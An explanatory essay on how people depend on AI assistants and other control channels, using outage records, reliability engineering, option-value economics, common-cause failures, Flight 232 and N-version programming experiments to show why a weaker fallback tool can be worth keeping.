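# Redundancy and single points of failure in the channels through which people control outcomes

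## Control channels and what it means to depend on one

A control channel is a means by which a person turns a choice into an outcome. Examples include a bank account, a secretary, the ability to drive and an AI assistant that drafts letters or repairs code. Most people have many channels and lose little when one of them stops. But when a single channel becomes so capable that they move nearly everything onto it, they lose many kinds of control at once if it fails, its price rises steeply or its provider ends access. Reliability engineers have long studied the same problem in machines, and supply-chain researchers have studied it in firms that buy a vital part from one supplier.

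Marcel Bucher, a professor of plant sciences at the University of Cologne, worked in this way for about two years. In a *Nature* column, whose opening appears in Briefly's *When two years of academic work vanished with a single click*, he says he used ChatGPT daily for correspondence, course outlines, funding proposals, edits to his papers, lecture preparation, exam questions, the analysis of students' answers and interactive teaching. He found it reliable in the sense that it was "always available". Then he switched off the option that let OpenAI use his data. According to the OECD incident record *Professor Loses Two Years of Academic Work After ChatGPT Data Deletion* (2026), this deleted his chat history with no warning and no way to recover it.

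Bucher lost stored work while ChatGPT kept running, but on the morning of 3 September 2026, people with similar habits lost access to the tool itself. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error at OpenAI shut some users out of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex from about 7:43 Pacific Time until a fix at about 8:17. Xinhua also reports that Anthropic's Claude models returned errors until 9:16 and that some services of Grok, SpaceXAI's assistant, were down for about three and a half hours. In *Widespread AI outage underway*, Walker (2026) called outages common but the loss of all three at once unusual.

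An interruption of an hour or two mostly makes people wait. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a longer one. Ten heavy users in South Korea, most of them students or young professionals, went without large language models (the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT) for four consecutive working days and wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. For many tasks, they fell back on web search, other people or their own skill, and the work was usually slower or rougher. One graduate student stopped polishing the English of her messages to her professor. A private English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime because finding materials took so long. Participants postponed other tasks until the study was over.

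A few tasks had no fallback. An undergraduate who had only ever written code with ChatGPT told the researchers that she would have stayed out of the study if a coding assignment had fallen in those four days. ChatGPT is a single point of failure for her coding, meaning a component whose failure alone stops the system from doing its job. The graduate student could still write her e-mails without it, only less well, so it is not a single point of failure for that task. The term therefore applies task by task, and a person can depend heavily on an assistant overall while being helpless without it in only one or two things. Oh and colleagues chose participants for their dependence and told them in advance how long the break would last, so the study is better evidence of what dependence looks like than of how common it is.

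### Capability and availability

A channel's capability is how many different outcomes it can bring about, and how well, while it works. Its availability is the share of time, or the probability, that it works when wanted. *Reliability and Availability Definitions* (1999) adds that the system must be functional "in a specified environment". This condition matters to people because an assistant may be running perfectly in its data centre and still be unavailable to a passenger on a train without a signal, or to an employee whose company has blocked it.

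Military engineers have distinguished a system's availability from its capability since the early 1960s, when an American advisory committee on weapon systems defined "system effectiveness" in terms of availability, dependability and capability (*Maintainability, Availability & Operational Readiness Engineering Handbook, Volume 1*). The *Operational Suitability Evaluation Handbook* (2022) from OPTEVFOR, the US Navy's test and evaluation force, gives the example of a system that always hits its target if fired but does not support the mission because it is rarely available to be fired.

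The simplest way to combine capability and reliability is to multiply them. If a tool makes an hour of work worth $100 when it works, but it works only half the time, it yields $50 an hour on average. A plainer tool that makes an hour worth $60 and works 95% of the time yields $57, so it is the better choice for someone who can have only one. Benchmark scores and product demonstrations measure only capability, so a buyer who goes by them will pick the $100 tool.

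Multiplying produces an average that treats every lost hour alike, which hides how much the timing matters. Losing the assistant for an hour does almost no harm if the work can wait until the afternoon, but it does a lot if a grant application is due at noon.

### Failing rarely and coping with failure

Engineers distinguish between Bucher's "always available" and "reliable", which mean much the same in everyday speech. *Reliability and Availability Definitions* defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified time, whereas availability concerns only whether it works at a given moment.

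Two assistants can have the same availability but very different reliability. Suppose one breaks down once a year for 87.6 hours, and another breaks down once a day for a little over 14 minutes. Each works 99% of the time. If breakdowns strike at random at a constant average rate, the probability of working for *t* hours without one is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average time between the end of one breakdown and the start of the next. For the first assistant, *m* is about 8,672 hours, and the chance of getting through an eight-hour day without a breakdown is 99.9%. For the second, *m* is about 23.8 hours, and the chance is 71%. This difference matters for a day-long task that must start again after an interruption, but the availability figure doesn't show it. A second tool is most useful during the long yearly breakdown, because a 14-minute gap may end before the person has opened anything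 else.

Resilience is the ability to keep or regain function after a disruption. The provider, the user or both can have it. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records a disturbance in which Anthropic announced at 9:50 UTC that it was investigating, had identified a cause by 9:58 and had deployed a fix by 10:08. The service looked normal again at 11:08, 78 minutes after the first announcement. Anthropic recovered fairly quickly, but whether a given user got anything done in those 78 minutes depended on what else the user had at hand.

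The standard vocabulary of computer dependability, set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. In a set of slides, Jean-Claude Laprie drew the three as a chain in which an activated fault produces an error inside the system, the error spreads until the service fails, and that failure is in turn a fault for whatever relies on the service. On 3 September, the routing error was a fault inside OpenAI's system that led to a failure of ChatGPT for some users. For a lecturer preparing a class that morning, that failure was a fault in the lecturer's own working arrangements, which might or might not go on to harm the class.

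Avizienis and colleagues name preventing, removing, forecasting and tolerating faults as the four means of dealing with them. Preventing and removing faults in an AI service is the provider's job, and a subscriber can do almost nothing about either. But a subscriber can arrange some tolerance without anyone's permission, as a lecturer does by keeping last year's notes or a second tool on the laptop. Because resilience and reliability are different properties, a person can become more resilient by adding a tool that is less reliable than the one already in use.

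### Many options within one channel

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function, so that one failure does not end it. It is easy to overestimate the redundancy of an AI service that offers many ways in, because they can all fail together. A Claude subscriber can open the website, call the models from a program through the API (the interface that software uses), write code in Claude Code or hand over office tasks in Claude Cowork, and can choose among models of different size and price. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, the Claude API, and Claude Code* (2026) describes a single incident on 13 November 2026 that affected all four products. Another disturbance ten days later produced errors in Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) relays reports that fifteen of OpenAI's services had problems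 at once on 3 September.

Two tools are separate channels only to the extent that one can keep working when the other stops. Using several products gives some protection against a fault confined to one of them, but none against a suspended account or a fault in infrastructure they all share. The variety is still useful for other reasons, since a smaller model may be cheaper and a coding tool does things that a chat window does badly.

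That makes separateness a matter of degree, and tools from different companies are not necessarily separate. One participant in the study by Oh and colleagues, a content creator, said that when she wanted another perspective she preferred to switch from ChatGPT to Grok rather than consult other people. Grok would count as a second channel on most days, but on 3 September both assistants had problems during the same hours, when a colleague would still have been available. SpaceXAI traced its disruption to an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" it had affected, so other firms were relying on that centre too. However, Xinhua found no public confirmation that the failures at the three companies had a common cause.

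### A running example

An invented example helps quantify these distinctions. A person has two channels. Assistant A is a highly capable AI assistant, and Fallback B is a simpler tool from another provider. A can do everything B can.

| | Assistant A | Fallback B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct outcomes it can bring about | 1,024 | 8 (all among A's 1,024) | 0 |
| Availability | 99% | 95% | – |
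| Value of an hour of work | $100 | $60 | $0 |

The person uses one channel at a time, so running B alongside A adds nothing. A is a dominant channel because, while it works, it does everything B does, and at least as well. B is a fallback channel, which the person uses only when A is unavailable.

All the figures are assumptions. B reaches fewer than 1% of the outcomes A does, yet an hour with B is worth 60% as much as an hour with A. This is plausible if a few common tasks fill most of the working day. Bucher's list of daily uses has only eight entries despite the range of things ChatGPT can do, although each entry is a kind of task and much broader than a single outcome. The zero for "neither" is unrealistically low, since participants in the diary study could still do a good deal unaided and could put some work off. But it keeps the arithmetic simple, and it fits the student who could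 not code without help. The assumption that A dominates is also a simplification, because two of the participants who turned to other people during the study found them more helpful than a language model.

Three further conditions apply unless stated otherwise. First, each channel either works fully or does not work at all, although real incidents often affect only some users or some requests. Second, a failure interrupts work but does not destroy what the person has stored, so the example differs from Bucher's loss. Third, the two channels fail independently, so a breakdown of A does not change the probability that B breaks down. The events of the morning of 3 September are a reason to be wary of this third condition.

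At 99% availability, A is down for 1% of the 8,760 hours in a year, which is 87.6 hours, or slightly more than three and a half days. That equals about 67 incidents as long as the one on 23 November, or more than one a week. If outages fall evenly over day and night, someone who works 2,000 hours a year would be at work for about 20 of those hours. B, at 95%, is down for 438 hours a year, five times as long as A.

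B is useful only when A is down, which is 1% of the year. The person can then reach eight outcomes if B is working and none otherwise. For the rest of the year, the person can reach 1,024 outcomes with or without B. These figures can make B look not worth keeping, especially since it breaks down more often than A and can do nothing that A cannot.

How much, then, is B worth to a person who already has A? Researchers have proposed formal measures of how much control an agent has over what happens to it. One of these, empowerment, expresses in bits how far an agent's actions can determine its future states. If B disappeared while A was working normally, would such a measure of the person's control fall?

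## Why a weaker channel can be worth keeping

There is a short argument that the person would lose nothing of value if B disappeared:

1. A channel is worth what it lets a person achieve.
2. Whatever B lets the person achieve, A lets the person achieve at least as well.
3. Therefore, B is worth nothing to a person who already has A.

This is good advice for someone who can have only one channel. But the second premise is true only while A works, so the argument supports its conclusion only for those hours. During the 87.6 hours a year when A is down, the person can achieve nothing through A, but B, if it is up, still offers eight outcomes.

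In decision theory, one option dominates another when it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. A does not dominate B in this sense, because B does better when A fails and B works. (A is still a "dominant channel", since that term describes it only while it works.) Having both channels does dominate having A alone, if we ignore the resources needed to keep B.

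### What the fallback is worth in a year

With two channels that fail independently, the year divides into four parts.

| A | B | Hours a year | Value of an hour with both channels | Value of an hour with A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 8,238.8 | $100 | $100 |
| Up | Down | 433.6 | $100 | $100 |
| Down | Up | 83.2 | $60 | $0 |
| Down | Down | 4.4 | $0 | $0 |

B makes a difference only in the third row. Its yearly value is therefore 87.6 × 0.95 × $60, or about $4,993, minus the cost of keeping it. In general, the value is

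*H*(1 − *a*)*bv* − *c*,

where *H* is the number of hours in which the person wants a channel, *a* is A's availability, *b* is the probability that B works when A is down, *v* is the value of an hour with B, and *c* is the yearly cost of keeping B.

A's hourly value does not appear in the formula, so if A became ten times as useful and broke down just as often, B would be worth as much as before. B becomes less valuable when A becomes more reliable. At 99.9% availability for A, B's value before costs falls to $499.

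The $4,993 figure assumes that the person works around the clock. B is worth $1,140 a year, or $95 a month, to someone who works 2,000 hours a year, and $114 to someone who uses A for only 200 hours. Keeping B may require a subscription, and it takes time to learn B and keep copies of one's work where B can reach them. A light user could reasonably decide to go without B.

Some of the simplifications overstate B's value. If the person could produce $20 of work an hour with no channel at all, B would add only $40, and the round-the-clock figure would drop to $3,329. It would drop further if some of the work could wait, as it could for many participants in the South Korean diary study. B could be worth more if A fails just before a deadline, when a lost hour may cost far more than average. The 95% figure holds only if B works as often during A's outages as at other times and the person can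 still use it after months of neglect.

### Preference for flexibility

Economists have a theory of why people keep options they expect not to use. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices among menus from which a person will later pick one item. Kreps allowed for people who prefer a combined menu to either of the menus that went into it, whereas on the usual view a menu is worth as much as its best item, so adding a worse item doesn't change its value.

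*Closure operators* (2022) compares two diners. Alice ranks *x* first and can predict her choice perfectly, so she cares only about the best item on the menu. Bob may turn out to share Alice's tastes or to rank *y* first, so he has a reason to want both on the menu, even if he is more likely to choose *x*.

Kreps's theorem states when a person's ranking of menus fits this description. Besides being complete and consistent, the ranking must never put a menu below a part of itself, and if an addition is worthless to one menu, it must also be worthless to any larger menu that contains the first. Given a finite number of possible items, a person with such a ranking behaves as though each menu *M* had the value

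*V*(*M*) = Σ max *u*(*x*, *s*),

where the sum runs over possible future tastes *s*, and the maximum is over the items *x* in the menu. Flexibility has value because the person picks the best item after learning which taste has come about.

The person with A and B has no doubts about taste and will always prefer a working A. The uncertainty is about what will be on the menu. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) provides a formula with room for both kinds of uncertainty. The menu depends on an objective state, such as which services are running, and the person's liking for the items depends on a taste that only the person learns. If taste is fixed, the formula reduces to

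*V* = Σ φ(*i*) max *u*(*x*),

where φ(*i*) is the probability of state *i*, and the maximum is over the channels that work in that state. A alone is worth 0.99 × $100 = $99 an hour. With B as well, the total is $99 + 0.0095 × $60 = $99.57. The difference of 57 cents, over 8,760 hours, is again $4,993. Nehring (1999) also studied plans that lead to different menus in different states, using an axiom (a basic assumption about how people rank such plans) that expresses a preference for "more opportunities in expectation". Keeping B fits that phrase well, since it adds an option in some states and removes none in any.

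In Kreps's model, a weaker item is worth having only if the person might come to prefer it. The case for B is easier to make because it depends on whether A might become unavailable, not on whether the person's tastes might change. B is worth having even for someone who is certain they would never choose it over a working A, so "I would never use it" is not a good reason to cancel it.

The probabilities are also easier to estimate than a person's future tastes, because providers publish records of outages. But those records cover only the kinds of trouble that have already happened. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini extended Kreps's analysis using his later suggestion that people value flexibility because they expect contingencies they cannot foresee. A user who has never had an account suspended may leave that possibility out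 of A's 1%. In that respect, $4,993 is probably too low.

### A ceiling on the price of A

Besides helping when A is down, B can help during the 8,239 hours a year when both channels work and the person uses only A. This counts against the first premise of the argument against B, at least if "what it lets a person achieve" means the work done through it.

Suppose A costs *p* dollars an hour and B is free. The person gains 100 − *p* with A and 60 with B. They will pay for A only if 100 − *p* is at least 60, so the most they will pay is $40. Without B, they would gain nothing by giving up A, so they will pay up to $100. If A's provider charged $70, a person without B would keep paying and gain $30 an hour, while a person with B would switch and gain $60.

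The $40 ceiling applies when the person can decide hour by hour. If the price is fixed in advance, the person has to allow for the 5% of the time when B is down, which raises the ceiling to $43 for each hour that A works ($100 − 0.95 × $60). The ceiling also rises by whatever B costs to use, so if B costs $10 an hour, the hour-by-hour ceiling is $50.

A fallback protects a single customer by making it bearable to leave, but it will not change a large provider's prices. If many customers have something like B, a provider that charges more than $40 will lose them, so it has a reason to stay below that price. Customers with no fallback then benefit without paying for one, so people may keep fewer fallbacks than would be good for them as a group. The $40 ceiling matters less where competition is strong, and it has no effect if another provider sells an assistant as good as A for $25.

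All this depends on what B's own provider charges. The question arose after the economist Burton Weisbrod observed in 1964 that people who might someday visit a national park would pay something to keep it open. *Resource allocation with probabilistic individual preferences* objects that the amount depends on the price they will face when they go. If the seller can charge each visitor exactly what the visit is worth to them, nobody gains by visiting, and nobody should pay for the option. Krashinsky (1987), in *Option Demand Revisited*, accepted the objection but still found Weisbrod's idea useful, partly because sellers may be unable to set prices that way.

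If B's provider could charge $60 an hour whenever the person needed B, it would take the whole $4,993, and A's provider could again charge up to $100. A fallback is safer if its price is fixed in advance or if the person owns it outright, such as a program on a laptop or the ability to do the work unaided.

### Whether people pay for a standby

Transport researchers have tried to measure how much people value a service they keep in reserve. Geurs (2007), in *Public transport option values*, surveyed people living near two Dutch regional railway lines and obtained 779 usable questionnaires. Respondents chose between packages with different train services and monthly local taxes. Car users who had not taken the train in the past year, but would consider it if they unexpectedly had no car, valued keeping the line open at about €12 a month on average. Regular passengers valued it at about €20.

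Part of the €12 is probably an expected benefit, the same kind of quantity as B's $4,993. *Option value of passenger transport* (Kuster, 2021) defines the expected benefit as the probability of a trip times what the traveller would gain from it beyond the fare. This is above zero for anyone who would take the train when the car broke down. The rest of the €12 is a premium for security, the extra that a cautious person would pay, as with insurance. Geurs treated the whole €12 as this premium, on the assumption that people who do not use the line get no ordinary benefit from it, which seems too strong.

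The evidence that the value exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. The Dutch respondents answered hypothetical questions, and the estimates leave out people over 65, who may have more reason to worry about losing the ability to drive. Estimates from elsewhere vary a lot. Kuster lists household values of £2 to £4 a week for a British railway line but £11 to £37 a year for a British bus network. Kuster also proposes looking at what people actually buy, such as breakdown cover, car-sharing memberships and second cars, although some people buy a second car partly for prestige.

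### Where the comparison with investing breaks down

Investors also hold assets that look inferior on their own. To explain why, Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, first rejected the rule that an investor should seek only the highest expected return. A portfolio's expected return is the weighted average of its assets' expected returns, so an investor who follows that rule can do no better than to put everything into the asset with the highest expected return. Markowitz thought diversification was so obviously sensible that any rule that never favoured it had to be wrong. He proposed that investors should also dislike variance, the average squared distance of the return from its expected value.

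The variance of a portfolio depends on how its parts move together. Suppose an investor holds *n* assets in equal amounts, each with variance *s*², and every pair has correlation *r*. The portfolio's variance is the sum of *n* terms of *s*²/*n*², one for each asset, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*²/*n*², one for each ordered pair. This comes to

*s*²[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*].

As *n* grows, the first part shrinks towards zero and the second approaches *rs*², so when *r* is positive, adding assets cannot bring the variance below *rs*². Markowitz noted that sixty railway securities diversify a portfolio less well than a mixture of railways, utilities, mines and manufacturers. By the formula, sixty assets with a correlation of 0.5 have 51% of the variance of a single asset, slightly more than the 50% for two uncorrelated assets.

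Similarly, one fallback channel that fails independently of A can be worth more than a long list of tools that tend to fail with A. But an investor receives an average of the returns in a portfolio, while a person with two channels can use whichever is better at the moment. The next table shows how much this difference matters. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how widely the value of an hour varies.

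| Arrangement | Average value of an hour | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | $99.00 | $9.95 |
| B alone | $57.00 | $13.08 |
| Half of each hour's work on A and half on B | $78.00 | $8.22 |
| A, with B when A is down | $99.57 | $4.47 |

Splitting the work evenly, as an investor would split money, costs $21 an hour on average and lowers the standard deviation by less than $2. Keeping B in reserve cuts the standard deviation by more than half and slightly raises the average. Markowitz wrote that an investor can gain expected return at a certain rate by accepting more variance. A person with a fallback doesn't face that tradeoff and only has to consider the cost of keeping B. Expected value alone can therefore justify keeping B, whereas in Markowitz's argument it could never justify diversification.

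Markowitz also conceded that one asset might have such a high return and low variance that an investor should hold nothing else. Channel A looks somewhat like that asset, since it has a better average and a lower standard deviation than channel B. Someone comparing the channels as though they were shares could easily conclude that B should be dropped.

### When everyone takes the same precaution

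Diversification can protect each institution in a group while making it more likely that they all fail together. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed this for banks. Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, restate the model with two banks and two independent assets. Each asset's final value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *s*, and a bank fails if its holdings are worth less than *d*.

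If each bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability *d*/*s*, and both fail with probability *d*²/*s*². If both banks instead hold half of each asset, and *s* is at least 2*d*, each fails with probability 2*d*²/*s*². Their holdings are then identical, so they fail together. When *d* is a tenth of *s*, diversifying cuts each bank's risk of failure from 10% to 2% but raises the risk that both fail from 1% to 2%. Wagner concluded that full diversification is no longer desirable when a joint failure causes extra damage.

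Cadenas and colleagues accept the calculation but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. They measure risk by the loss that a bank has only a given small probability of exceeding, and by that measure diversification generally helps. They also add the two banks' holdings together and find that the chance of an overall loss is the same whether neither bank diversifies or both diversify equally. However, combining the holdings lets one bank's surplus cover the other's shortfall. That is reasonable if the banks have merged or would rescue each other, but it leaves out the extra damage from simultaneous failures that worried Wagner.

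Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, studied the same conflict from a bank regulator's point of view. Each bank wants to spread its risks, but if all banks do so in similar ways, many may fail at once, and the economic damage tends to grow faster than the number of failures. Their models suggest that regulators could encourage banks to diversify differently from one another.

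Fallback channels behave somewhat better than shared portfolios. Suppose one colleague uses only A and another uses only B. The chance that both are stuck at a given moment is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%. If each gets access to both channels, they get stuck only at the same time, and the chance of that is still 0.05%. In the banking model, the chance of joint failure doubles because a very bad result on one asset drags down both banks, even when the other asset has done tolerably well. Fallback channels avoid this because a working B is just as useful however badly A has failed.

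This holds only if B can serve everyone who turns to it. If all of A's users keep the same fallback, they will switch to it at the same time when A fails, perhaps in numbers it cannot handle. The advice from Beale and colleagues then applies to channels too. An office whose staff keep different fallbacks is more likely to have someone who can still work.

### Making A more reliable instead

One could still object that the money spent on B would do more good if it went towards making A more reliable. *Prevention and Precaution*, by Courbage, Peter and colleagues, uses economists' distinction between self-protection, which reduces the probability of a loss, and self-insurance, which reduces its severity. Making A more reliable is self-protection, and keeping B is self-insurance.

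During an outage of A, B yields an average of $57 an hour (0.95 × $60), while preventing the outage would yield $100 an hour. B is therefore worth as much as a 57% cut in A's downtime, which would raise A's availability from 99% to 99.57%. If the money spent on B would buy a larger cut, the objection holds for average value. Each measure also makes the other less valuable. Once the person has B, preventing an hour of outage gains only $43, and the more reliable A becomes, the less often B is needed.

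Two arrangements with the same average can differ greatly in how often the person has no working channel. If A works 99.57% of the time and has no fallback, the person is without a channel for 37.7 hours a year. If A works 99% of the time and B is in reserve, the figure is 4.4 hours. Someone who mainly fears being helpless should prefer the second arrangement. But B covers only eight outcomes, so someone who urgently needs one of the other 1,016 is better off with a more reliable A or a different fallback.

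Caution is not necessarily a reason to spend more on reliability. Such spending makes outages rarer but doesn't help when one happens, so in the worst case a person has paid and is stuck anyway. Some measures reduce both the probability and the severity of a loss, as a premium plan would if it broke down less often and offered a smaller model when it did. Peter and Zhang (2026) found in *Risk aversion, prudence and self-insurance-cum-protection* that prudence, which in economics means a particular dislike of extra risk when one is already badly off, lowers the best amount to spend on such measures. Risk aversion also lowers it when the probability of loss is above a certain threshold, but has the opposite effect below that threshold.

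The larger difficulty is that ordinary subscribers often cannot buy reliability. They can pay for B, but they cannot repair a routing error in the provider's network. Even a perfect network would not help someone whose account the provider had closed or who could no longer afford it. The objection is much stronger for an organisation that runs A on its own machines, because it can fix faults itself and no outside provider can cut off its access.

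## How redundancy reduces failure, and when backups fail together

In the running example, a person who keeps B as a fallback has no working channel for only 4.4 hours a year if A and B fail independently. If the two tend to fail together, the person will be without a channel for longer, and separate outage records for A and B won't show this, even if they are accurate.

### Series and parallel

Parts are in series if a system needs all of them, and in parallel if any one of them is enough. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on be the availabilities of *n* parts that fail independently. The availability of the whole system is

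*a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ

for parts in series, and

1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) … (1 − *a*ₙ)

for parts in parallel.

Each part added in series makes the system less reliable. A chain of ten parts that each work 99% of the time works only 90% of the time. Adding a part in parallel has the opposite effect, because the system stops only when all the parallel parts are down at once. A and B are both down 0.05% of the time, or 4.4 hours a year. A third independent channel as reliable as B would cut that to 13 minutes a year.

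Most real arrangements mix the two. Suppose A and B come from different companies, but the person reaches both through one phone and signs in to both with one account. Suppose also that both companies run their models in the same cloud region, a group of data centres that a cloud provider operates in one area. The dependency chain is then

phone → login → cloud region → A's own service *or* B's own service.

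Only the last link offers a choice. Engineers look for the weak points of such a system by listing its minimal cut sets. A cut set is a set of parts whose joint failure stops the system, and it is minimal if any one of those parts, by still working, would keep the system running.

| Minimal cut set | Number of parts | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 1 | A laptop that can also reach the assistants |
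| Login | 1 | A separate account for B |
| Cloud region | 1 | A fallback that runs somewhere else |
| A's own service and B's own service | 2 | A third tool |

A single point of failure is a minimal cut set with one member, so each of the three shared parts is one, even though this person pays two companies. If each shared part is down 0.1% of the time, and A and B are still available 99% and 95% of the time overall, the person has no working channel for about 29 hours a year.

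Some remedies fail in practice. A laptop, for example, does not help if signing in requires a code from the missing phone. A plain program that runs on the laptop itself and needs no account does not depend on the phone, the login or the cloud region, so it may protect this person better than a third excellent online assistant.

### One cause that stops both channels

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several parts. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* credits the nuclear industry with leading the study of such failures and dates the first guideline on modelling them to the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. The simplest model in use is the beta-factor model, in which β is the fraction of a part's failures that come from a shared cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains that this model assumes a shared cause always disables every part in the group.

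Take two identical parts, each down for a fraction *q* of the time. The shared cause accounts for β*q* of that, and the part's own troubles account for the remaining (1 − β)*q*. Both parts are down for a fraction of roughly

β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]².

If *q* is 1% and β is 10%, this comes to 0.108%, compared with 0.01% for independent parts. Joint downtime is almost eleven times as long, even though nine-tenths of each part's failures are independent of the other part. The first term makes up nearly all of the total, which is why PTC's version of the model leaves out the second.

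A and B are not identical, but the same reasoning applies. Let one shared cause be present 0.1% of the time and stop both channels, while their total availabilities stay at 99% and 95%. The shared cause is then responsible for a tenth of A's downtime and a fiftieth of B's. During the other 99.9% of the time, A must be down about 0.901% of the time to bring its total to 1%, and B must be down about 4.905% of the time to bring its total to 5%. Joint downtime is

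0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00901 × 0.04905 ≈ 0.00144,

which is 0.144%, or 12.6 hours a year.

The time with no working channel has almost tripled, although each channel on its own is as reliable as before, because the chance that B is down when A is down has risen from 5% to 14%. B's average value has fallen by only a tenth, so a person who cares mainly about always having a working channel has much more reason to worry about shared causes than a person who cares about average output.

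The shared cause also limits what further backups can do. When two good tools share a weakness, a rather bad tool without that weakness is a better addition than another good tool with it. A third tool that is 95% available and subject to the same cause would lower joint downtime from 12.6 hours to 8.9, and no number of such tools could bring it below 8.8 hours, the time for which the shared cause is present. A third channel that worked only half the time, but failed independently of everything else, would lower joint downtime to 6.3 hours.

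### Flight 232

The DC-10 that flew as United Airlines Flight 232 had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, any one of which was designed to be enough for continued flight and landing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), each system drew its power from a different engine, and the designers ran the pipes along separate routes, keeping some of them away from places where engine fragments might strike. The manufacturer had shown regulators that the aircraft met a rule that no single engine failure may jeopardise safe operation. But the pilots had no way to move the control surfaces by hand.

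On 19 July 1989, a fan disk in the aircraft's tail engine broke apart in cruise. Inspectors had missed a fatigue crack in the disk. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. The three systems form a cut set of three parts in a diagram of the hydraulics alone, but adding flying debris to the diagram makes the tail engine a cut set by itself.

The crew still had the two wing engines. An off-duty training pilot on board worked their throttles, one in each hand, and the crew steered for about half an hour by varying the thrust. The aircraft reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but crashed on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 111 were killed, and another passenger died 31 days later.

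Steering by thrust gave far weaker control than any of the three hydraulic systems, and the aircraft kept pulling to the right. Thrust steering was still available because it did not need hydraulic fluid. A fourth hydraulic system with pipes through the same part of the tail would have given much better control, but it might well have failed with the other three.

### Voting against wrong answers

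During an outage, a person can usually see which channel is working. Wrong answers are harder to deal with because they can look just like right ones. Someone who asks two assistants the same question and gets different answers learns only that at least one is wrong. With three, they can take the majority answer.

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that appeared in print in 1956, analysed this method for machines. He fed the same information to three copies of a machine and took the output of the majority. Suppose each copy errs independently with probability η. Exactly two copies err with probability 3η²(1 − η), and all three err with probability η³, so the majority is wrong with probability

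3η² − 2η³.

Three machines that each err 10% of the time yield a majority that errs 2.8% of the time.

The device that counts the votes can also fail. If it gives the wrong output with probability ε, the probability of a wrong result becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

A long computation has to repeat the vote many times. Von Neumann found that if ε is below one-sixth, the error rate settles at a stable level, which is about 10% when ε is 8%. If ε is one-sixth or more, the error rate drifts towards one-half, and the output becomes as uninformative as a coin toss.

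This was the most favourable arrangement. A construction that covered any network required ε to be below 0.73%, and it roughly tripled the number of parts for every extra step in the computation, which von Neumann called impractical. In his alternative, a bundle of many lines carries each signal, and groups of three lines vote. Some of those lines are copies of one another and would tend to be wrong together, so he did not assume their errors would be independent and added a component that shuffles the lines before the next vote.

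Copies of a physical part can fail almost independently if they wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy* contrasts them with programs, whose faults are design faults. Two copies of a program contain the same fault and fail on the same input. Software engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and a computer takes the majority output. The proposal assumes that programs written by teams that don't communicate will fail independently.

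### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

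Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. The researchers' test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once in two cases.

In their table of joint failures, one program from Virginia failed in 323 cases and one from Irvine failed in 936. If these failures had been independent, the two programs would most likely never have failed together in a million cases. But the Irvine program failed in all 323 cases where the Virginia program failed.

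The students had made the same mistakes separately. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds. At least two overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails only on a random half of them. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs, and both fail on 0.25%. Multiplying the two overall failure rates would give 0.0025%, which is a hundred times too low.

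Knight and Leveson's experiment used a single problem, and the programs had at most about a thousand lines. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

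A person with two assistants, A and B, has a milder form of this problem. Suppose A breaks down ten times a year. If A and B fail independently, the person should find B already down when A breaks down about once in two years. With the shared cause described above, this should happen about three times in two years. Telling these rates apart with any confidence would take many years of records, so drawing the dependency chain is a more practical check.

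### Correlated errors in language models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the same specification to five agent systems, which used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200-case screening. At least two of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

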